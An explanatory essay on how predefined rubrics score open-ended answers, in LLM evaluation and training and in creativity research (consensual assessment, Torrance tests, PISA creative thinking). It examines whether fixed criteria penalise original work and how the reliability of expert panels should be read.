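# Predefined rubrics and originality in open-ended model outputs

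## How rubrics score open-ended answers, and what counts as original

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer. Teachers have used rubrics for decades to mark essays and projects. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use them too, first to measure the quality of a model's answers and, since 2025, also to train models on the scores. Whoever writes a rubric normally does so before reading any of the answers. Applying the same list to every answer is fair in one sense, but an answer can be excellent in a way the rubric's writer did not foresee. Such answers might be scored inconsistently, or they might tend to lose marks, and the difference matters a great deal when a model is trained on the scores.

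### From answer keys to rubrics

Some tasks have answers that a simple program can check. A sum has one right result, and code either passes its tests or fails them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its well-rewarded answers more likely, works well on these tasks because the checker can assign the reward. But such a checker needs a known correct answer, which many domains lack, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

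Writing a poem, planning research and advising on how to run a park are tasks with no single best answer. The education researcher Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, calls such tasks divergent and says that two works that look nothing alike can be equally good. He adds that no recipe leads to high-quality work, however precisely a student follows it.

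Without an answer key, early automatic measures compared the words of an answer with those of one reference answer. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that good answers scored low if they took a different route from the reference, and that the measures tracked human preferences poorly. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, developers began using language models as graders instead. An LLM judge needs no reference, but it has biases, such as scoring long answers and its own answers too highly. Developers gave the judge increasingly detailed instructions, which gradually became rubrics, often a separate one for each prompt. The largest early example is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 dialogues, or about ten for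 each.

Researchers soon used rubrics for training too. Developers had already trained models on written safety rules, and in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to questions in medicine and science, using the rubric score as the reward. Because physicians are expensive, they had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer. The references improved the results, but they also partly bring back the old problem, since a criterion drawn from one good answer may reflect what that answer happened to do rather than what the task needs.

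*Rubricon* (2026) instructs a model to write a list of criteria that can "evaluate any possible response" and amounts to "the recipe for the ideal answer". Sadler claimed that open tasks have no such recipe, and much of the disagreement about rubrics is over whether he was right.

### What the score adds up

The arithmetic is short. For each criterion the judge decides whether the answer meets it, counts 1 for yes and 0 for no, and multiplies by the weight. The score is the sum of those products divided by the total positive weight:

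score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight and m is the judge's score of 1 or 0. *ExecRubrics* (2026) uses this form. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, which subtracts points. Gunjal and colleagues phrase such criteria positively ("avoids misinformation"), so all their weights are positive and the divisor is the sum of the weights. Either way, an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

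Qualities outside the list cannot raise this score. The sum also treats the criteria as independent, as *ExecRubrics* notes, so a feature earns the same points whether the answer needs it or is ruined by it. Sadler objects that a competent marker sometimes finds a work so outstanding in one respect that its weaknesses elsewhere should hardly count, which a weighted sum cannot reflect. It also leaves out combinations of qualities, even though six criteria already form 15 pairs.

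Universities had reasons for accepting these limits. Until the mid-1990s, Sadler writes, many markers relied on holistic judgement, giving a single verdict on the whole work without scoring separate criteria. Students could not see how markers reached that verdict, and it could conceal a marker's tiredness or prejudice. Published criteria told students in advance what would count. But when Sadler talked to academics about how they marked, they recognised a recurring embarrassment. A work would strike them as brilliant even though it was not outstanding on every criterion. Sometimes they could explain why by naming a quality that was crucial to their verdict but missing from the list. Sadler calls the listed criteria preset and the missing ones emergent, meaning that an assessor can state them only after seeing an answer that calls for them. The rules did not allow markers to count emergent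 criteria, so some quietly adjusted the other scores to reach the total they wanted.

### Novelty, originality and two properties of a good measure

Novelty is how much an answer differs from the usual ones, regardless of its quality. An original answer is both novel and good. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In the psychologists Runco and Jaeger's 2012 wording, the "standard definition" of creativity "requires both originality and effectiveness", where "originality" means little more than novelty. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025), which applies the definition to a type of neural network, describes both terms as underdefined, since one researcher may take effectiveness to mean usefulness and another may take it to mean beauty.

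The requirement that an answer have worth excludes what *Creativity in AI* (2024) describes as original nonsense, such as the output of a random process. Some theorists would drop this requirement, arguing that novelty can itself be the value in the visual arts, and others would add surprise as a further condition. Scoring a model's answers requires the worth condition, because otherwise random text would score highest. Many strange answers are bad, so a low score for a strange answer is not evidence against a rubric unless the answer is also good.

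Rubrics tend to be reliable, meaning that repeated or independent ratings of the same work agree, and splitting a vague scale into yes-or-no checks can improve agreement between raters. Validity, or how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, is harder to achieve. Chen and colleagues warn that judges can agree strongly on rubric scores that have no connection to the outcome people care about. They cite JudgmentBench, a set of expert legal tasks, where the rank correlation with the correct order of quality was only 0.150 for rubric scores, against 0.908 for comparing answers in pairs (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). This is one benchmark in one profession, and it does not isolate original work, but it shows that even a rubric that looks careful can measure quality poorly.

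### A park plan without bins

In a hypothetical case, a council asks for a plan to reduce litter in a park, and its rubric has five criteria with weights that total 10. Three plans are conventional. A fourth removes all the bins and asks visitors to carry their litter home.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Carry-home plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bins | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
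| Enforcement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Public information | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost estimate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear wording | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.5** |

Suppose a panel of experienced park managers reads all four and thinks the carry-home plan is the best, because it reduces the rubbish staff have to collect. Yet that plan has by far the lowest rubric score. Three things could have gone wrong.

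One problem is omission, where no criterion covers an answer's merit. The managers' reason, less rubbish to collect, is not in the table, so the plan gets no credit for it. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that this problem is inherent to rubrics, because a rubric's dimensions are fixed when it is designed and creative work can have value on other dimensions. Specialists in educational testing have an older term for this gap, construct underrepresentation.

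In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove that for any finite set of criteria, each treated as a quantity that varies from answer to answer, there is some measure of true quality that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. Predicting that measure from such a sum is no better than guessing the average every time. The proof works because the weighted sums fill only a small part of the space of possible quality measures, so one can pick a measure at right angles to all of them. The theorem shows that such a measure exists, but whether it resembles anything people value in park plans or poems is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they treat it as a mathematical guarantee that fixed rubrics fail across tasks. Gupta and colleagues themselves do not offer it as a refutation of fixed criteria in real settings.

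A criterion can also contradict a good answer by demanding something the answer rightly leaves out. The carry-home plan, for example, cannot earn the three points for "More bins" without becoming a different plan. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, gets around this problem by treating its criteria as alternative good approaches and passing any response that meets at least one. An answer then doesn't have to meet every criterion, but somebody must still have thought of its approach beforehand. The rule also loses a lot of information. All four park plans would pass, so the results would not help the council choose among them.

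The remaining failure is misjudgement, where the judge applies an existing criterion badly. Suppose the carry-home plan posts wardens at the gates to remind visitors to take a bag. A judge who expects enforcement to mean fines gives the enforcement line 0, when a careful reader would have given it 2, for a total of 0.7. Chen and colleagues report that LLM judges favour answers from their own model family even when the criteria are fully objective, marking wrong answers as satisfactory at rates of up to 50%.

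The omission and the contradiction need different changes to the rubric, and making only one may not be enough. A better judge would not fix either problem. The carry-home plan scores 0.5 in the table. Adding a criterion "less rubbish to collect" with weight 3, which only this plan meets, corrects the omission. Its score rises to 8 out of 13, or 0.62, level with Plans B and C but still behind Plan A at 0.69. Rewording "more bins" as "says where the rubbish will go", which all four plans meet, corrects the contradiction. If this is the only change, the carry-home plan scores 0.8, again level with B and C and behind A. With both changes, it wins with 0.85 against Plan A's 0.69.

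*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can go wrong, some of them similar to these failures. Its "rigid" and "misaligned" rubrics, which predictably penalise good answers that do what the prompt asked, come close to contradiction. Its "missing criteria" is narrower than omission because it covers only requirements that the prompt implies and the rubric leaves out. It would not cover the carry-home idea, which the prompt did not imply. The study also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. However, what counted as essential was decided by a panel of five expert personas that a language model generated from the task instructions alone. Such a check can catch a rubric that departs from what an expert would expect in advance, but it cannot catch a merit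 that nobody would expect.

### Telling a penalty from noise

The park example is not evidence about real rubrics, and real cases would be weak evidence too if someone had picked them for looking unfair. When two measures of quality are both imperfect, the answers that one ranks highest will on average rank somewhat lower on the other, by chance alone. Sadler's conversations have a similar limit. He found that overall verdicts and criterion-based scores disagree, and said that either can be higher than the other, but he set aside the question of which is more common, so the disagreement could be noise.

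A systematic penalty would look different. Unusual answers would score lower than conventional answers *that experts consider equally good*. To see it, a researcher needs a measure of quality that does not come from the rubric, for instance independent ratings by experts who receive no criteria (consensual assessment), and a separate measure of novelty. Imagine a hundred pairs of park plans. The experts rate the two plans in each pair as equal, but one is conventional and the other is not. If the rubric is merely noisy, the unusual plan will get the lower score in about half the pairs, and anything from 40 to 60 would be unremarkable. Seventy would be hard to put down to luck. With answers of every quality, the same comparison becomes a regression:

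rubric score = a + b × expert rating + d × novelty + error

Noise leaves d near zero, and a penalty makes it negative. The expert ratings have to be reliable, because if they aren't, and unusual plans really are better or worse on average, part of that difference ends up in d. The experts may also have their own bias for or against unusual plans, in which case d measures the rubric's bias relative to theirs. The result should hold for several tasks and rubrics, since one badly written rubric can produce a negative d on its own. Averaging over more judges is a useful check because it reduces random error but not shared bias.

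Careful human markers can help identify the failure behind a negative d by applying the same rubric to the same answers. If the penalty disappears, the LLM judge was misjudging. If it remains, the rubric is more likely at fault, and the experts' reasons are evidence of how. A good answer that loses points for something it was right to leave out points to contradiction, while praise that matches no line of the rubric points to omission. Sadler proposed a stringent test of the criteria themselves, which is to search for undoubtedly outstanding works that do not excel on every criterion, and for works that are strong on every criterion but not very good. The criteria cover what quality means only if both searches find nothing.

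## Expert ratings without criteria: poems and stories

The consensual assessment technique, which psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982, may offer a way to measure quality without a rubric. Experts rate works for creativity by their own standards.

Amabile thought that researchers had studied creative individuals but neglected their circumstances, such as their relationships and the constraints on their work (Jeffries, 2012, *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*). She was responding to this gap rather than trying to fix rubrics. The existing tests suited the older interest in individuals because they measured lasting differences between people. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) add in *Consensual Assessment* that many of these tests were considered objective but scored answers by the test author's own intuitive idea of creativity. A rubric for poems can have the same weakness.

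### From a pile of collages to a score

Hennessey and colleagues set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The researcher gives everyone the same open-ended task. In Amabile's best-known one, people get cardboard, glue, coloured paper and about 15 minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly".
2. The researcher recruits judges who know this kind of work well enough to have formed their own standards. Many people can judge a collage, but far fewer can judge a computer program.
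3. The judges work alone. They get no training, no definition and no criteria, and they may not confer.
4. They compare the works with one another and not with the masterpieces of the field. Each judge sees them in a different random order, so that an effect of the order can't pass for agreement.
5. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check that "creative" does not just mean "well made" or "likeable".
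6. The researcher calculates how far the judges agree. If the reliability is about 0.70 or higher, the average of their ratings becomes the work's score.

The procedure uses an unusual definition, in which a work is creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree" that it is. Appropriate observers are people familiar with the domain. Amabile used this definition for measurement, but in her theory she kept the familiar idea that creative work is both novel and appropriate.

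This definition mentions no feature of the work itself. A haiku rubric that lists imagery, syllable count and a reference to nature has no points for a joke about counting syllables, even if the joke is the poem's whole merit. But a poet on a consensual panel who likes the joke can give the poem a 6. Judges can apply what Sadler called an emergent criterion as soon as they notice it, so the procedure cannot exclude an unforeseen merit in advance. The judges may still miss the joke. They also bring expectations, since Hennessey and colleagues require them to have developed "implicit criteria" over the years. But unlike a fixed rubric, a judge can drop an expectation when a work defies it.

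Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, report that in Amabile's collage data the judges' creativity ratings correlated at 0.81 with their ratings for novel use of materials, at 0.13 with technical goodness and at −0.26 with neatness. A teacher could easily put neatness in a collage rubric, but those points would have gone slightly more often to the works rated less creative. Someone who had seen these correlations could write a better rubric that included "novel use of materials", but most of the judge's job would still be deciding what counts as a novel use.

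### Eighth-graders, poets and students

Works are easier to compare when they respond to the same task, but most writing outside the laboratory doesn't. The consensual assessment technique lets judges rely on their own idea of creativity, and the instructions in one of Baer's earlier studies included the line "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery". In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004) dropped the requirement of a common task. They used 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders, who had collected their best writing in folders for a national survey. In some classes the pieces came from as many as 30 different assignments. Thirteen judges (writers and editors, teachers, and psychologists who study creativity) read everything, sorted each genre into low, medium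 and high piles, and then gave each piece a score from 1 to 6. They worked by post and never discussed their ratings.

The reliabilities were 0.940 for the stories, 0.957 for the narratives and 0.868 for the poems. Baer and colleagues attributed these high figures to the unusually wide range of creativity in a national sample. Judges agree more easily when the works differ a lot, so they might agree much less about a set of uniformly competent answers, which is often what a language model produces.

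In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked whether judges need to be experts. They gave 205 college students about ten minutes each to write a science-fiction haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. Reliability was 0.832 for the poets and 0.935 for the student judges, so the students at first appeared to agree with each other more than the poets did.

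### Why a panel looks more unanimous than its members

They did not. The coefficient in all these studies, Cronbach's alpha, describes the average of a panel's ratings and not the ratings of any one member. Roughly speaking, it is the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size and kind. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so alpha climbs as the panel grows, even if no two judges agree any better than before. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the relation:

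panel reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two of them. Working backwards from 0.832 for ten poets gives an r of about 0.33. Working forwards again, one poet has a reliability of 0.33, two have 0.50, five have 0.71 and ten have 0.83. For the students, r is only about 0.12, and it takes roughly a hundred of them to reach 0.935. Kaufman and colleagues calculate that ten students would have managed just 0.575. (They adjust the poets' figure too, to 0.804, which is puzzling because there were already ten poets.)

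The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for the other panels. The two rows for short stories by college students come from later studies by the same group.

| Works | Judges | Panel reliability | Implied correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 eighth-grade stories | 13 experts | 0.940 | 0.55 |
| 103 eighth-grade narratives | 13 experts | 0.957 | 0.63 |
| 102 eighth-grade poems | 13 experts | 0.868 | 0.34 |
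| 205 student haiku | 10 poets | 0.832 | 0.33 |
| 205 student haiku | 106 students | 0.935 | 0.12 |
| 205 student short stories | 10 writers | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 205 student short stories | 10 students (average of 100 random panels) | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Baer and colleagues checked agreement between single judges by correlating three randomly chosen pairs for each genre. The average correlations were 0.76 for stories, 0.79 for narratives and 0.66 for poems, much higher than the table implies. These averages don't fit the alphas they reported. Thirteen judges make 78 possible pairs, so the few pairs chosen may have happened to agree unusually well. The table's lower figures seem safer to rely on because they use every judge's ratings.

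A correlation of 0.33 means that one poet's ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in another's. Experts therefore agree about poems as panels, but barely as individuals. Checking a rubric against expert opinion on poetry takes about five poets to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 19 to reach 0.90. A single expert's verdict, even a distinguished expert's, is a poor standard for deciding that a rubric has got a poem wrong.

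### How much expertise it takes

Even when averaged across a hundred students, the student ratings of the haiku correlated with the poets' ratings at only 0.216. Unreliable ratings lower a correlation, but that explains little here. The usual correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises it only to about 0.24. So the students as a group agreed on something, but it was mostly different from what poets mean by creativity.

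Kaufman and colleagues also found that the poets rated more harshly, averaging 3.09 against the students' 4.47. This finding is harder to trust because the instructions asked for roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which should put everyone's average near 3.5. The students' averages for individual poems also run as high as 6.88, though the maximum rating was 6. There was an error in the scale or the data, but simply shifting or stretching the scale would not change the correlation.

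Experts and novices agreed more about stories than about poems. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) repeated the design with short stories and found that expert and novice ratings correlated at 0.71. They had expected college students to be more familiar with fiction than with poetry, which may plausibly explain the difference.

*Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "quasi-experts" for people who have more experience than novices but no recognised standing. Forty-one of them rated the same 205 stories, and their average ratings correlated with those of the ten professional writers at 0.89. Among the subgroups, students doing creativity research agreed most closely with the writers (0.91), followed by working English teachers (0.86), trainee elementary teachers (0.80) and trainee English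 teachers (0.77). Random panels of ten novices had an average correlation of 0.56, with a range from 0.22 to 0.76, so a researcher who recruits ten undergraduates might get ratings that match the writers' fairly well or very poorly.

In their second experiment, 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated pictures of five mousetraps. The engineers' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.52 with the engineering students' and at 0.29 with the psychology students'. The researchers conclude that quasi-experts are poor substitutes for experts in technical fields. They may be right, but with only five items, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to almost 1, however many people do the rating.

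Novices may be able to learn to rate work without being given criteria. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment by Dollinger and Shafran, who showed non-expert judges 16 drawings along with experts' ratings of them. The judges' ratings of a fresh set of drawings correlated with the experts' at about 0.9. Kaufman and colleagues (2009) point out that the set had only 20 drawings, that the "novices" had backgrounds in psychology, and that no untrained group rated the drawings for comparison. Training also breaks a rule of the technique. Still, judges can learn an unstated standard from scored examples, at least for simple drawings.

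### Nobody wins a Nobel Prize by checklist

Baer has argued in several papers that the judgment of experts working without criteria should be the standard. Nobel committees, he and McKool write, "don't apply rubrics, complete checklists, or score tests". They ask people who know the field. If a test ranked a minor playwright above Shakespeare, critics would reject the test. Experts do make mistakes, but Kaufman and Baer (2012) argue in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that only other experts can overrule them. If expert opinion is the best available measure at the top of a field, it should also serve for a schoolchild's story.

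The argument works well against the view that a rubric could overrule a whole field, but less well against rubrics in general. The fact that committees choose without checklists does not show that they choose better that way. Some expert panels also use written criteria. Kaufman and colleagues give applications to the US National Science Foundation as one example of expert judgement, and that agency tells its reviewers to assess intellectual merit and broader impacts.

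Prize committees also differ from Amabile's panels in that their members usually talk to each other. Someone who sees what is good about a strange book can point it out, and the others can look again. Consensual assessment forbids such discussion, so a judge who alone spots an unforeseen merit can only give a high rating, which has little effect on the average. If nine judges give a poem 3 and the tenth gives it 6, the poem scores 3.3 and ranks below one that everybody gave a 4.

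Kaufman and Baer also raise an objection to their own position: experts owe their standing to a field's current rules, so expecting them to welcome work that changes those rules is odd. Research on whether younger scientists accept new theories more readily than older ones has given contradictory results. Kaufman and Baer reply that everyday work rarely overturns anything, which is a fair answer for haiku written in ten minutes. It is less reassuring for research proposals, where an expert bias against novelty would be a serious problem.

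### Agreement on the wrong thing

Hennessey and colleagues claim that agreement between judges is by definition validity here. If appropriate judges independently agree that a work is highly creative, it "must be accepted as such". The haiku study shows how much this depends on which judges count as appropriate. A hundred students produced a more reliable set of scores than ten poets did, and the two sets were largely unrelated. Reliability doesn't show which set is right. The choice of judges settles that beforehand, and Kaufman and colleagues concede that even experts may use the wrong standards, misunderstand the instructions or have an agenda.

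One of Hennessey's experiments shows that judges can share an influence unrelated to the work. Three groups of undergraduates rated the same collages, made by children and adults. One group was told the artists' true ages, another was given the ages reversed, and the third was given no ages. Both groups given ages rated the collages higher than the third group did. Reliability was good in all three groups, so the standard check could not reveal the shared influence.

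Shared taste works in the same way. *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?*, a critique of the technique (usually abbreviated CAT), describes case studies of decorated Easter eggs. Artists and craftspeople valued the eggs' beauty and the risk of working on something so fragile. Priests and ethnographers cared about tradition and mostly disliked departures from it. Either kind of panel might well be reliable, but an egg that broke with tradition could do well with one and badly with the other. Whether a rubric seems to penalise unusual eggs may therefore depend on which panel a researcher checks it against.

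Published studies probably make experts look more unanimous than they are. Kaufman and Baer mention a study by Hickey of children's musical compositions in which three composers did not agree. Hickey could not use their ratings and relied on those of the music theorists and teachers, who did agree. This follows the rules of the technique, but it means that ratings tend to be left out of the results when the judges disagree.

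### Loose rules and expensive judges

In *A Scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) collected examples of how researchers have applied the technique and found little consistency. Some studies used two judges and one used 134. Rating scales had between three and ten points, often with no reason given. In one data set each judge seems to have made around 3,564 ratings, so it is hard to believe that they carefully compared every work with the rest. Some researchers let judges practise and discuss beforehand. Researchers often don't report whether they told judges to compare the works with each other or with the field at large.

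The statistics also vary. If one judge always scores two points above another, their scores are perfectly consistent but never equal. Alpha ignores that gap, while some other coefficients count it as disagreement. The gap doesn't affect how works are ranked if both judges rate all of them. When judges rate different subsets, a work's score depends partly on which judge rated it.

Cseh and Jeffries do not say which choices are right, nor did they measure how much each one changes the results. Their examples give more reason to distrust comparisons between studies than to distrust the method. They also warn that adding judges can inflate the apparent consensus. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a larger panel's average is more stable, but that does not mean the individual judges agree more.

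A simpler objection is that consensual panels take a lot of work. Baer and colleagues needed 13 people to read 308 pieces, and the resulting ratings, about 4,000 of them, apply only to those pieces. Because judges compare works within a set, the same poem would score lower among better poems. Researchers can connect two sets by putting a few of the same works in both, but Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that full standardisation is impossible. A grader with a rubric can score a single new answer in seconds, while a panel needs other works to compare it with. Panels are therefore much better suited to checking a rubric on a sample than to replacing it.

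### The judge who gave it a 1

*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* argues that disagreement between judges of creative work is often informative, because people tend to argue about things that are new. Averaging their ratings treats that disagreement as error. The paper reanalyzes ratings of imaginary creatures that 872 eighth-graders had drawn and described, sorting the creatures by the spread of their ratings as well as the average. Teams of three teaching artists had rated them with high reliability, around 0.9. One pupil drew nothing and explained, "It's a ghost so you can't see it." Another pupil's creature was a "book called Smile", which two judges rated 4 out of 5 and the third rated 1, perhaps because a book did not seem to be a creature.

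The book's average is 3, the same as for a creature that all three judges found middling. On a five-point scale, a work that gets a 1 from one of three judges cannot average more than 3.67, even if the others give it full marks, so the top-ranked works are those that no judge strongly dislikes. The paper doesn't show whether original work suffers more from this than other work, because it selects small groups of about ten works by their ratings and then guesses at the judges' reasons. A 1 can also be correct, since a pupil who draws an invisible ghost may have had a clever idea or may just want to finish early.

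A statistical approach called judge response theory keeps more of the information in each rating. Cseh and Jeffries point to it as an alternative to alpha, and Myszkowski (2024), in *Item Response Theory for Creativity Measurement*, introduces creativity researchers to the wider family of models that it comes from. Those models came out of educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of each question. Here the work takes the place of the pupil and the judge takes the place of the question. A common version is:

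chance that judge j gives work i at least score k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼₖ)))

Here θ is the creativity of the work, and b is the level of θ above which the judge is more likely than not to give a score of k or higher. A strict judge has high values of b. The term a measures how sharply the judge's scores follow θ. Suppose a work has θ = 0 and two judges both have a = 2, but for a score of 4 or more the strict judge has b = 1 and the lenient one has b = −1. The strict judge has a 12% chance of giving at least a 4, and the lenient one has an 88% chance. The model therefore treats a 4 from the strict judge as much stronger evidence of creativity, while a plain average counts both judges' 4s equally. The model also gives little weight to a judge whose a is close to zero, since those ratings hardly depend on the work's creativity.

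This helps with strict, lenient and careless judges, but it may work against unforeseen merit. The usual model gives each work a single θ, inferred from what the judges' ratings have in common. If one judge consistently responds to a quality that the others overlook, that judge's ratings will follow θ poorly, so their a will be low and the model will discount their ratings. The scores alone can fail to distinguish such a judge from a careless one.

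Researchers can tell them apart by asking judges for their reasons, but the classic procedure rules that out during rating. Baer and McKool insist that researchers must not ask judges to explain or defend their scores. Researchers also need those reasons to tell an omission in a rubric from a contradiction. *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* suggests bringing the judges back afterwards to discuss the works they disagreed on. This would leave the independent ratings intact and let the judge who gave the book a 1, and the two who gave it a 4, explain why.

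## Written criteria for originality in tests and classrooms

Baer would have experts judge creative work without written criteria, but psychologists have used written rules to score originality since the 1960s. The best of these rules list the usual answers and count any relevant answer not on the list as original, so nobody has to foresee a good answer.

### A list of common answers

The American psychologist E. Paul Torrance published the best-known tests of this kind in 1966. Their tasks include turning an unfinished figure into a picture and thinking of unusual uses for cardboard boxes. Torrance gave the tasks to a large sample of people and listed the common answers, roughly those that at least 5% of them gave. In the drawing tests, an answer on the list earns no originality points and any other relevant answer earns one. If many people in the sample turned a circle into a face, someone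 who draws another face gets 0, while someone who draws a drain seen from below gets 1. The scorer has to recognise the common answers but doesn't need to have thought of the original ones in advance.

The same method would work for the hypothetical park plans. If the council listed bins, fines and posters as the usual proposals, the carry-home plan would earn an originality point even though no council member had expected it.

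The OECD used this principle in 2022, when PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds, first tested creative thinking. The OECD's *Measuring creative thinking* defines originality as "statistical infrequency", a definition it takes from the psychologist Guilford. The OECD thought it unreasonable to expect unique ideas from 15-year-olds, so an idea counts as original if relatively few other students suggest it.

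In one item, a library plans to install ramps for wheelchair users, and students suggest an original feature that would help them reach the books. The two conventional themes in the coding guide are a conveyor belt on the ramp and other ways of automating it. The scorer then applies three rules.

1. An answer that doesn't fit the task gets no credit.
2. A fitting answer with an unconventional theme gets full credit.
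3. A fitting answer with a conventional theme gets partial credit, or full credit if it develops the theme in an innovative way.

| Suggested feature | Theme | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor belt | Conventional | Partial |
| Conveyor belt with voice control | Conventional, with an innovative addition | Full |
| Anti-slip surface | Original | Full |

The guide gives examples of original themes too, such as brakes or using the ramp as a bookshelf, but scorers can accept others.

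The third rule leaves room for judgement. In another item, students write a conversation between the Sun and the Earth, and the conventional themes include heat, weather and seasons. One student wrote about seasons but received full credit for a humorous treatment with original details about the Sun's brightness. The scorer had to recognise the humour without help from a list.

*Scoring methods and coding design in the PISA CT Rescoring project* explains that the OECD chose the criteria scorers could apply most objectively because PISA needed comparable results from scorers in 64 countries and economies. What counts as unusual still depends on who else took the test. Anti-slip surfaces are ordinary on real ramps, and they counted as original only in comparison with other teenagers' suggestions. The OECD's measure of originality is closer to a measure of novelty within an age group, plus a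 check for relevance. *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment* adds that cultural familiarity may affect how such tasks and scoring criteria work in different countries. Scoring a language model against a list of teenagers' common answers could also be misleading, since the model might give the same rare-looking answer every time.

### Rare, relevant and not very good

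The relevance check excludes nonsense, but a relevant and rare idea can still be poor. A ramp that doubles as a bookshelf might put books within easy reach or block the way, and both versions would get the same score under a rule about themes. Torrance's points also add up across answers, so five weak but rare ideas score higher for originality than one brilliant idea.

The OECD acknowledges that PISA's scoring could not identify the most creative responses in each country or judge their overall creative value. It therefore organised a rescoring, described in *Seven Questions About Creativity and Creative Thinking*, in which more than 100 judges from 14 countries rescored nearly 38,000 responses by 14,830 students. According to the OECD's *Creative minds in action*, the judges came from creativity research and first gave each response a holistic score from 1 to 7. They then scored each idea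 separately for appropriateness (0 to 2), originality (0 to 3) and value (0 to 3). For each task, two judges scored at least 100 responses and compared results until their scores had a correlation above 0.75. One of them then scored the rest.

The OECD found that the three separate scores accounted for about 66% of the variation in the holistic scores. The other third might include merits that no criterion covered, but some of it must be inconsistency, because even the same judge would not give the same work identical holistic scores twice. The 66% could also be too high, because judges gave the holistic scores first, and a good overall impression may have raised their later scores on each criterion. The result therefore doesn't show whether the criteria missed a lot of merit or very little.

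The rescoring also shows that rarity is a poor measure of quality. In two problem-solving tasks, the five most common types of idea made up over 60% of all ideas, and students who suggested common types scored higher for overall quality than those who suggested uncommon ones. Many students ignored the constraints of the harder task, which may explain part of the difference if their off-target ideas tended to be unusual. The OECD's *What makes creative ideas creative?* also cites research suggesting that students find it hard to think originally and appropriately at the same time.

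Yet after the OECD controlled for the overlap among the three scores, originality explained more of the judges' holistic verdict, on average, than appropriateness or value did. These results are compatible because the judges' definition of originality included "imaginative" and "innovative" as well as "uncommon", so a judge could give a low score to an idea that was merely rare.

### Thirty indicators and five mousetraps

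Another approach is to describe good unusual work in general terms, as the Creative Solution Diagnosis Scale does for useful products. *Measuring Creativity for Innovation Management* (Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley, 2011) lists the scale's 30 indicators under four headings: effectiveness, novelty, elegance, and "genesis", which means opening up new ideas beyond the immediate problem. Raters score a product on each indicator from "not at all" to "very much".

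Some indicators are conventional, such as whether the product is safe. One of the genesis indicators is "the solution suggests new norms for judging other solutions", which rewards showing that the usual criteria are inadequate. The carry-home park plan could score well on it, because it shifts attention from the number of bins to the amount of rubbish. Such broad wording makes omission less likely, but it leaves much more to the rater, who has to recognise a new norm without being told what it might be.

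Cropley and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use the scale. They showed 323 Californian students pictures of five mousetraps and kept the responses of the 268 who answered at least 90% of the questions. The raters' alpha was 0.948, which the researchers take as evidence that non-experts share an understanding of the indicators. In *Measuring Functional Creativity*, Cropley and Kaufman (2012) found a similar alpha of 0.96 with 203 raters using the same scale.

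These figures are high largely because there were so many raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an alpha of 0.948 from 268 people implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between any two of them, and a panel of ten would have an alpha of about 0.40. Cropley and colleagues also give an alpha for each mousetrap alone, from 0.851 to 0.961. Because each of these alphas covers a single product, it can only show that raters agreed on which indicators fitted that mousetrap best, not on which mousetrap was best. The indicators were highly consistent with one another (0.96), but this may be because raters who liked a mousetrap scored it higher on every indicator.

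In an earlier study by Haller and colleagues, summarised by Cropley and colleagues, ten experts (design teachers) and five novices used the scale to rate phone holders designed by 55 art students. The novices' reliabilities ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and most of the experts' from 0.75 to 0.96. Novices can evidently use the scale about as consistently as experts, but consistent raters may still prefer different designs.

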